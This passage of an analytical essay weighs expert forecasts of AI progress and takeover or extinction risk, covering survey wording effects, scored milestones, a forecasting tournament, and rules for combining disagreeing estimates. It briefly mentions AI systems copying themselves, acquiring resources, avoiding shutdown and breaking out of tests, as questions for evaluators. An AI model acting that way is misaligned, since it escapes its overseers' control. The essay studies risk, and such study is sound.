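Another change of wording had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI reaching a milestone. The others gave the probability that it would do so within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the 50 per cent point for all tasks was 17 years ahead in the first version and 34 years ahead in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

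The combined date also hides how much people disagree. AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Here *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the milestone by year *t*. If half the respondents are 90 per cent sure that AI will do every task by 2035, and the other half give that only a 10 per cent chance, the average reaches 50 per cent in 2035, although no respondent gives that probability for that year. The disagreement in 2016 was nearly this extreme. Alexander noted on his blog Slate Star Codex that several researchers were practically certain of such AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 per cent chance or less by 2100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst has to make judgements in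 both the fitting and the averaging.

The forecast date for all tasks has moved closer in every survey, by one year, then thirteen, then five. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the direction alone is weak evidence that researchers are too cautious. The size of the second move is more revealing, because it came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. A forecast that changes by thirteen years in one year cannot have rested on much knowledge of what was coming.

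Specialists on another panel give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists alongside superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that surpasses a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Although this definition leaves out physical work, which AI Impacts includes, the experts' date is eight years later than the one AI researchers gave in 2024.

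Forecasts of what a panel will conclude can be checked later, but they are easy to misreport. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader objected that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. These are different quantities, because someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

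The evidence on arrival dates mostly supports Aaronson. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts cannot have a track record of predicting AGI, and small changes in the question move their dates by decades. Still, researchers did better than Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia, because they spread their probability widely. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2026. That chance was a reason to prepare early, but anyone who remembered only the date 2061 would have missed it.

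### Essays, theorems and laundry

People still disagree about whether human-level AI exists, so nobody can score the forecasts of its arrival. Specific milestones, such as a machine writing a decent school essay, are easier to judge. The 2016 survey asked about 32 of these, and Alexander compared the median forecasts with what had happened by 2023.

Eleven of the milestones were due by then. AI reached five of them within about a year of the forecast date, including winning at poker (2019) and writing a high-school history essay (2023), both in the predicted year. The other six were late: AI still could not fold laundry as well as the best people, translate as well as a fluent amateur, match a human at telephone banking, beat the best players of StarCraft or Angry Birds, or beat beginners at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes' practice. Six other milestones arrived several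 years early, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Alexander called this accuracy mind-boggling. Angry Birds was the only late milestone that the researchers had been 90 per cent sure AI would reach on time.

Then he looked at the 2022 survey. Nine of the milestones had been reached by 2023, all earlier than the respondents expected. They had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so early. Some milestones had already been reached when the survey was taken. For example, the respondents expected an AI to beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted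 order and the actual one.

This comparison is too harsh, because Alexander was writing only a year after the survey. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so by 2023 a forecast could have proved too late but not too early. If each of the 32 milestones had had a 10 per cent chance of coming so early, about three would have done so. Eight did, but some of them had already happened, and the eight were not independent, since a single program accounted for five.

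Alexander thinks researchers answer by how hard a task sounds. They put an easy-sounding task about three years away, a medium one five to ten, and a hard one about fifty. Those estimates happened to fit in 2016, but by 2022 the medium tasks were months away or already done. He tested this explanation by comparing the two surveys. If researchers had kept to the same dates, the forecasts would not have moved between 2016 and 2022. If they had given the same number of years out of habit, the dates would have moved six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

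AI has advanced faster than researchers forecast, particularly in mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2023 they still expected this to take 22 years, until 2045, and expected solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27. OpenAI's model settled Erdős's question about unit distances in May 2026, about 40 years earlier than the 2016 forecast for publishable theorems and 19 years earlier than the 2023 one. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported in November holds up, it beat the forecast for Millennium problems by 24 years. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120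 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. DeepSeek tested its own model, on an exam that had already been published and without the contestants' time limit, but the forecast was still wrong by decades.

Models can learn from their own attempts at mathematics problems because those attempts can be checked automatically, which helps explain these errors. Folding laundry doesn't provide exact feedback so easily, and Lee's experience with robots suggests that researchers could still be too optimistic about it. It would therefore be a mistake to correct all their forecasts by the same number of years.

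Practised forecasters may do better than researchers. Alexander cites an analysis of the website Metaculus by Vasco Grilo, who also co-wrote the review of Karnofsky's forecast. On 1,373 yes-or-no questions, Metaculus forecasts easily beat a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before. Their advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI, where the score difference was 0.88, compared with 1.25 overall. AI may be harder to predict, or the questions about it may have been harder.

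Forecasts for a single year can also fail. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked for the best score by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 per cent. This already exceeded the median forecast from people who had responded before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Those who responded afterwards gave much higher figures.

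Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the later group's small advantage could easily be luck. To show how such a tie can arise, Epoch cites two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thinks it is decades away. They can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree on how much more AI must improve after reaching high scores before it transforms the economy. An outsider therefore can't use a year of accurate benchmark predictions to decide which of them to believe.

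The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the time horizon, METR's measure of AI ability. An 80 per cent horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The experts saw an even chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

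The experts' two answers imply that progress will slow sharply. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach 8 hours around September 2027, since

log₂(8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings, and 1.2 × 7 months ≈ 9 months

but the median expert allowed until 2030. Medians from separate questions need not form one consistent forecast, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of data or electricity. If they simply found 8 hours hard to imagine, they were repeating the mistake of 2022. The institute itself has since concluded that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

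According to Portfolio, the public expected even less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts. The median expert expected far less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The experts' recent errors in forecasting progress in mathematics and software are a reason to move some way towards the companies' views on those subjects, but a much weaker reason to accept their predictions about the economy, where there are fewer results to check forecasts against.

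### Estimates of extinction

No forecast of human extinction has reached its target date, and nobody would survive to confirm one that came true. Researchers can test only whether the estimates are consistent, whether they depend on who gives them, and whether the forecasters have been right about other things.

In Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, giving an average of 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 per cent among participants at the conferences on general AI, 8 per cent among the most cited authors and 6 per cent among members of a Greek AI association. The estimated risk therefore varied fourfold depending on which group was asked, while the predicted dates had varied by only ten years.

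The AI Impacts surveys cover a broader group. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. Later surveys also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is closer to takeover because it includes outcomes in which people survive but lose power. The median answer to the general version of this question was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in December 2024.

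That doubling in the median overstates how much opinion changed. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few change their minds. The average rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all versions of the question used in 2024, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, just enough to bring the median to 10 per cent.

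The wording of a question also affects experts' answers. In 2023 AI Impacts put different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of researchers. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control apparently made the disaster seem more probable by suggesting how it could happen. Depending on the version, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent.

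Another problem is that most researchers do not reply. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that people unconcerned about AI risk were less likely to open the survey. If 10 per cent of those invited reply, and 51 per cent of them give at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the share among everyone invited could in theory be anything from 5 to 95 per cent, depending on the views of those who did not reply, though either extreme is very unlikely. The organisers found that most groups they could compare had replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but they could not compare people by opinions that those people had never expressed. The 2024 survey also probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

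Researchers who see a substantial chance of disaster do not necessarily worry about it most. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said this of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. A researcher can, without contradiction, give catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and worry more about something nearly certain. Still, estimates that people give only when surveyed may not reflect much prior thought.

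### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more considered answers. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams over several stages, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts on AI.

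| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not count, so the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of takeover. It is also not directly comparable to the 5 or 10 per cent in the AI Impacts surveys, which included disempowerment.

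Participants who doubted the danger argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places and that people would defend themselves. Those who were worried cited engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. The debate barely changed the medians. The institute's full report described "minimal convergence" after months of argument, with the largest disagreement over AI. The report called this puzzling because participants had been paid to persuade each other and had exchanged many arguments.

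Selection may explain part of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters are also a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. This doesn't show which group started closer to the truth.

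The organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100 in the usual way, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the most. People who did well at this tended to give lower risks. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If people who predict opinions well also predict events well, these lower estimates deserve more weight. However, the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, whom they knew well.

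Probabilities this small are also hard to express. The institute separately asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5 per cent when they gave percentages, but about one in 15 million when they gave odds and were shown examples of other rare events. The experts and superforecasters presumably found such numbers easier to handle, but the tournament had shown them a list of earlier estimates, many around 5 per cent, and some may have used those as a starting point.

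By 2025 enough of the tournament's short-range questions had reached their deadlines for the institute to score them. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

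The superforecasters were more wrong than the AI experts about the pace of AI, but this does not show that they underestimated the risk of extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the AI experts. Even when they assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk at half the experts' estimate without that assumption. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns what AGI would do once it existed, and results on mathematics problems provide little evidence about that.

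The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how high they put the risk of extinction. The record is a reason to discount both groups' sense of how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show whether 0.38 or 3 per cent is the better estimate of the risk. The gap may matter less in practice than it appears, because both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential risks.

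In a follow-up study, the institute brought together a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful question they found was whether an outside evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that even the answer to that question would probably close only a small part of the gap between the groups.

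## How much weight an outsider should give to expert opinion

In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, the worried group and the sceptics argued for eight weeks, and their estimates still ended more than a hundredfold apart. An outsider usually has less time and knows less, but still has to decide whose opinions to give weight to, and how much.

### What a novice can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none they trust, so they cannot mark the experts' answers. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they may still have:

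1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their past success.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it and exoteric if they can. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so novices can seldom judge an argument directly. The takeover debate is easier for them to judge than many technical disputes, because some of its important steps are exoteric, such as Natelson's point about how long power stations take to build and Guerzhoy's point about classifying photographs.

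A novice can also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert can answer all of the other's evidence and the other can't do the same, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much poorer signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. In the takeover debate, even having an answer to everything is an unreliable sign, because one side can always reply that a superintelligence would think of something else, and the other that people would find a way to stop it.

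Qualifications are less useful for identifying experts on AI takeover than for identifying experts in medicine. Goldman treats qualifications as a form of agreement among experts, because universities certify people who have mastered the methods, and accepted the facts, that the certifiers consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands machine learning, but no doctorate certifies the ability to judge whether AI could take over. If AI safety researchers began awarding one, it would mainly show that its holder had learned what AI safety researchers believe.

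Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies paid for by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the novice then has no unbiased expert to compare with the others. For example, researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. Companies that build AI, or funders who fear it, pay many of the people who study AI takeover full-time, so it is hard to find a group comparable to the researchers funded by non-profits.

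Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use it without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have a method. Forecasts of an AI takeover cannot build up a record like this, so novices can check only predictions about earlier steps, such as whether AI systems will escape from tests.

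Goldman adds that a correct answer is more impressive when there were countless possible answers. If 1,000 people answer three yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 125 will get all three right, and others will remember them. One reader of Aaronson's post on being wrong about AI told him that he had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky "right for the wrong reasons". By Goldman's standard, foreseeing that AI would matter greatly is weaker evidence of a reliable method than foreseeing how that would happen.

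Under the same post, Ernie Davis described his own failures at forecasting. In 1988 he was perfectly confident that nothing like YouTube would ever exist, because he did not realise how much bandwidth would grow. Nor did he foresee the boom in generative AI in 2010, 2016 or 2019. He then put the chance that AI would be the main cause of an apocalypse in the next 200 years below 1 per cent, but added that his predictions clearly weren't worth much. An outsider has good reason to give his estimate little weight, but his record is no reason to adopt a higher figure.

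AI Impacts includes expert opinion in a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, but notes that none of the expert groups is known to be skilled at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. One reader asked why others found this argument the least compelling of the ten, and another replied that five years earlier one could have made a good case that experts nearly all dismissed the danger. That is an exaggeration, since the median researcher in 2016 gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. Still, an argument from expert opinion can reverse when opinion changes, so it is much more useful for an outsider to know why opinion changed.

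Some writers are more sceptical than Goldman, who called his own conclusions "decidedly mixed". Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts suffer from much the same biases. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends trusting a doctor over an eight-year-old about a medical scan, but perhaps not about a coming apocalypse. Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain the difference, since doctors get feedback on scans but not on apocalypses. But a doctor knows more than a child about how fast a disease could spread, and a takeover scenario may depend on that.

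### Whom to count as an expert

An outsider has to decide who is an expert before counting how many experts agree. *Is my view contrarian?*, posted on the community blog LessWrong in March 2014, works through this problem. Its author expected the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence to be extremely bad and wanted to know whether experts disagreed. The most cited AI researchers seemed less pessimistic, but the author suspected that they knew a lot about current methods and had seldom thought or read much about the long run. The people who had done so held no standard credential. They were "scholastic experts", who knew the usual arguments and evidence but had no especially good record of prediction.

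The author had faced the same problem with atheism. Scholars who specialise in arguments about God's existence are probably mostly believers, but nearly all of them believed before they knew the arguments. Philosophers and physicists are mostly atheists. Whether atheism is a minority view among experts or the standard one therefore depends on which group counts as the relevant experts, and someone who already has an opinion will be tempted to pick the group that shares it.

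Even similar groups of experts can give different forecasts. At a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum physics, 51 per cent of those polled expected a useful quantum computer within 25 years, and nobody chose "50–100 years". Two years later, at another conference on the subject, 31 per cent of those asked the same question expected one within 25 years, and 21 per cent chose "50–100 years".

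One commenter argued that AI specialists of any kind are too narrow a group to consult, because the belief that AI will probably end in disaster is also a belief about humanity's long-term future, and it conflicts with what many other intelligent people expect. The commenter compared this to asking whether the Bible is right about God, which is a question for experts on religion in general and not just experts on the Bible. On this view, historians, economists, philosophers and politicians should count too, and superforecasters might be the best choice of all. This is a fair objection to polls that reach only people who study AI risk. But widening the group helps only if its new members look at the arguments, since historians who have never considered whether a machine could evade its supervisors would offer only first impressions.

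Another reader thought the point about theologians applied equally to people who study AI risk. Someone objected that parents raise children to believe in God but not to fear AI, so anyone worried about AI must have encountered the arguments before becoming worried. The reply was that watching *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* is enough to make children fear AI. Films may well make the conclusion feel familiar, but they hardly explain why only a minority of viewers become safety researchers.

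The post also discusses a way to avoid choosing a specialist group, adapted from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior*. Beckstead suggests starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would identify these people by signs that many others accept, such as academic or business success, rather than by how trustworthy they seem to you. You can disagree with their current views if you think they would agree with you after seeing your evidence.

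That last permission is easy to abuse, because most people who are convinced of something think that reading the right things would convince others too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, months of exchanging arguments hardly changed anyone's mind, which suggests that they are often wrong. The outsider can at least fix a rule for choosing the group before looking at what its members believe. But a rule that admits only people who have shown that they can reason about strange futures, though it sounds sensible, leaves out everyone who looked at the subject briefly, judged it unpromising and went to work on something else.

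### Ten experts who agree

Suppose an outsider gives a claim about AI takeover a 5 per cent chance, then learns that an expert believes it. Suppose also that such an expert would have a 60 per cent chance of believing the claim if it were true and a 40 per cent chance if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the outsider should multiply the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, so the probability rises from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

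Now suppose ten such experts agree. If their opinions are independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is given, one expert's opinion says nothing further about another's, each of them multiplies the odds by 1.5:

(1 / 19) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 / 19 ≈ 3.0

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of about 75 per cent. But if nine of the ten experts are only repeating the other one, the outsider should stop at the 7 per cent that one opinion justified.

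Goldman proves this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let *H* be the claim, and suppose that expert *X* already believes it. Learning that *Y* believes it too multiplies the odds by

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) / P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If *Y* follows *X* blindly, *Y* will agree whether *X* is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true if *Y* adopts 80 per cent of *X*'s true opinions and 80 per cent of the false ones, because the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8, which is also 1.

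Shared reading makes opinions about takeover less independent. If ten people worry because they have all read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the outsider has learned mostly what Bostrom thinks. Sceptics can share a source too, as Belkin and his colleagues did when learning theory misled them all.

The way experts are selected can weaken the evidence even more. If a journalist looks for ten experts who think takeover likely, the journalist will find them whether or not it is likely, so the outsider should stay at 5 per cent. The same is true of ten experts who think takeover impossible. Signatures on an open letter are nearly as uninformative unless readers also know how many people declined to sign.

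Ten independent experts who are each right 60 per cent of the time will rarely all believe a given claim. They would do so about 0.6 per cent of the time if it is true (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006) and about 0.01 per cent of the time if it is false (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). An outsider who finds ten experts in complete agreement should therefore suspect that they are copying one another, that somebody picked them for their opinion, or that they are much better judges than the outsider supposed.

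Most real cases lie between the guru and the ten strangers. If the ten experts fall into three groups, each of which shares one source, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5³ and the probability reaches about 15 per cent. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second expert may have separate evidence, as when another laboratory runs its own experiment. Or the second expert may have heard the first's argument, thought of objections the first missed, and found that the argument survived them. A security tester who has watched a model break out of a test and an economist who has estimated the returns to AI research are likely to be more independent than two people who read the same essay online.

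Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the guru and similar examples unconvincing. The principle can mislead, for example, when people adopt a surgeon's opinions uncritically but chose the surgeon by comparing the results of several. Their number is then some evidence of the surgeon's skill. Nobody has results to compare for takeover forecasts, so a large following is more likely to reflect how well the forecaster writes.

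### Whether to meet an opponent halfway

When experts disagree, an outsider needs to know how one person's opinion should affect another's. Philosophers have debated this mainly for epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each was confident before hearing the other's answer. Christensen holds that both should become much less confident, since neither has any reason, apart from the disputed sum itself, to think the other made the mistake. Richard Feldman similarly argued that peers who have shared all their evidence and still disagree should suspend judgement. Adam Elga defended giving a peer's view equal weight. On his view, you should give yourself the same chance of being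 the one who is right as you would have given before the disagreement arose.

Thomas Kelly objected that splitting the difference between experts ignores who reasoned well. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of takeover. One expert reads it correctly and says 20, while another misreads it and says 80. If both must move to 50, the correct reading counts for no more than the mistake, and the original evidence no longer affects what they should conclude. Kelly argued that a person who has judged the evidence correctly may be entitled to stay closer to their original view. However, the expert who misread the evidence feels just as entitled to do so.

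Able philosophers, including Kelly, reject the view that people who disagree should move towards their opponents. If those who hold this view moved halfway towards Kelly's, they would partly give up their own. Elga answered that a rule for handling disagreement has to exempt itself.

Elga also accepted that his rule gives little guidance when a dispute involves many connected questions. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about a dozen related matters, so neither regards the other as equally likely to be right to begin with. The same is true of AI takeover. Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about diamond machinery, the need for experiments and what AIs could get people to do, and either could cite the other's views on one of these as a reason to distrust the rest. That may be reasonable, but it lets each camp dismiss the other without learning anything from the disagreement.

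Experts on an esoteric question are more likely to be right about it than most outsiders, who therefore have every reason to defer to them. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) extends this deference to almost every question. Lewis thinks people should usually pay "scarcely any attention" to the view they find most persuasive and follow an idealised consensus of experts. Experts have no consensus on AI takeover, so an outsider who takes this advice has to construct one by choosing which experts to include and how to combine their views. The outsider is then relying on their own judgement of people rather than of arguments, and it isn't obvious that they judge people better.

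Modesty also makes opinions harder to count, as an example in *In defence of epistemic modesty* brings out. Adam gives a claim 80 per cent and Beatrice gives it 40. Beatrice moves to the average, 60, while Adam stays put. Charlie, who started at 40, now averages his own figure with the two he hears:

(80 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 60

The three original opinions average only 53. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because half of it was already included in Beatrice's. People can avoid this double counting by stating separately what the arguments suggest to them and what they believe after taking everyone else's opinions into account. Published estimates of the chance of takeover seldom make clear which of the two they are.

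### The average of 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent

An outsider who wants a single number has to choose a rule for combining the experts' estimates. Aaronson gave a joking example of such a rule in 2023, when he explained how he had arrived at a chance of about 2 per cent for the classic disaster in which a superintelligence with a goal such as making paperclips destroys humanity. He had taken the geometric mean of about 50 per cent, which his friends in the worried camp might consider sane, and about 0.1 per cent, which all his other friends might. He called this "a rigorous Bayesian methodology" that ensured both camps would sneer at him equally.

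The arithmetic mean adds the two probabilities and halves the sum:

(0.5 + 0.001) / 2 ≈ 0.25

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 1 and 1 to 999:

√(1 × 1/999) ≈ 0.032, which is a probability of about 3 per cent

The same two opinions therefore give 25, 2 or 3 per cent, depending on how they are combined. Aaronson's rule, which gives 2 per cent, has a technical fault. It gives √(0.5 × 0.999), or about 71 per cent, for the chance that the disaster does *not* happen, so the two chances do not add up to 100 per cent. Scaling both up until they do gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster, exactly the same result as using the odds.

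The other two rules suit different situations. If one camp is right about the risk and the outsider thinks it equally likely to be either, the arithmetic mean is correct, because there is a one-in-two chance of facing a 50 per cent risk. If both camps are making rough estimates from much the same evidence, and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them, the geometric mean of the odds is more natural. But a single extremely small estimate can lower the geometric mean dramatically. If Aaronson's sceptical friends had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the result would have fallen from 3 per cent to 0.1, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 25.

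Aaronson wrote that the worried camp's estimates ranged from 10 to 95 per cent. The table holds the sceptics' estimate at 0.1 per cent and varies the worried camp's.

| Worried camp's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 2% | 3% |
| 95% | 48% | 3% | 12% |

Replacing the most moderate worried expert with the most extreme one raises the arithmetic mean about ninefold. Keeping the 50 per cent estimate and changing only the averaging rule can change the result by a factor of eleven. A report that "experts on average" expect some level of risk therefore means little unless readers know which average was used.

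All three rules also assume that the experts hold no separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 5 per cent, and each then makes an independent discovery that raises their estimate to 20 per cent. All three averages give 20 per cent. But each discovery multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone who knew of both should reach odds of (1/19) × 4.75², or a probability of about 54 per cent. Averaging is safest when the experts have read the same things, as they often have in this debate.

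### Acting on a disputed probability

People can take precautions without agreeing on the probability. Suppose a takeover has probability *p* and would do harm *L*, and that a precaution costing *C* would remove a fraction *f* of the risk. On average the precaution is worth its cost if

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose an inexpensive measure, such as outside monitoring of the most capable systems, removes a tenth of the risk, and the harm is 100,000 times the measure's cost. The measure is then worth taking if the probability of the harm is above 0.01 per cent. Both of Aaronson's camps give estimates above that threshold, so they can support the measure while still disagreeing about the risk. For an expensive measure, such as halting development for years, the harm might be only 20 times the cost. If the halt removes half the risk, the threshold is 10 per cent. The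 arithmetic mean of Aaronson's two figures is above that threshold and the other averages are below it, so the case for a halt depends on which average is used.

A disputed probability is thus enough to justify a precaution if even the lowest credible estimate exceeds the threshold. For more expensive measures, the range of estimates has to narrow first. Experts may also disagree about *f*, which can even be negative. A halt in one country, for example, could let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, in which case a higher *p* makes the halt worse. Research is a good candidate for early action because it costs little and may settle part of the dispute. A reply in the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests working "as if" an unorthodox view were right, in case this leads to a discovery, while still believing what the experts believe.

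Critics object that this reasoning would justify spending resources on any sufficiently alarming claim. As *L* grows, the threshold shrinks, so a person can make up for a lack of evidence by describing a bigger catastrophe. Yudkowsky named the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he is refused. However unlikely the powers are, he can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. AI Impacts records a milder form of this objection in response to the argument that AI is risky because its effects will be large. Small actions can also have enormous effects through long chains of accidents, so the same reasoning would perhaps rule out even ordinary actions such as leaving the house.

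Staying at home could also set off a disaster, so without a reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other, the risks are no reason to prefer either. The mugger's threat fails for a related reason. He would make the same threat if he had no powers, so making it barely changes the odds that he has them, and a thousand people repeating it would add nothing. An AI system breaking out of a test environment is different, because that would have been less likely if AI systems always followed their instructions. It raises the probability of at least one step towards a takeover, regardless of how much harm a takeover would do.

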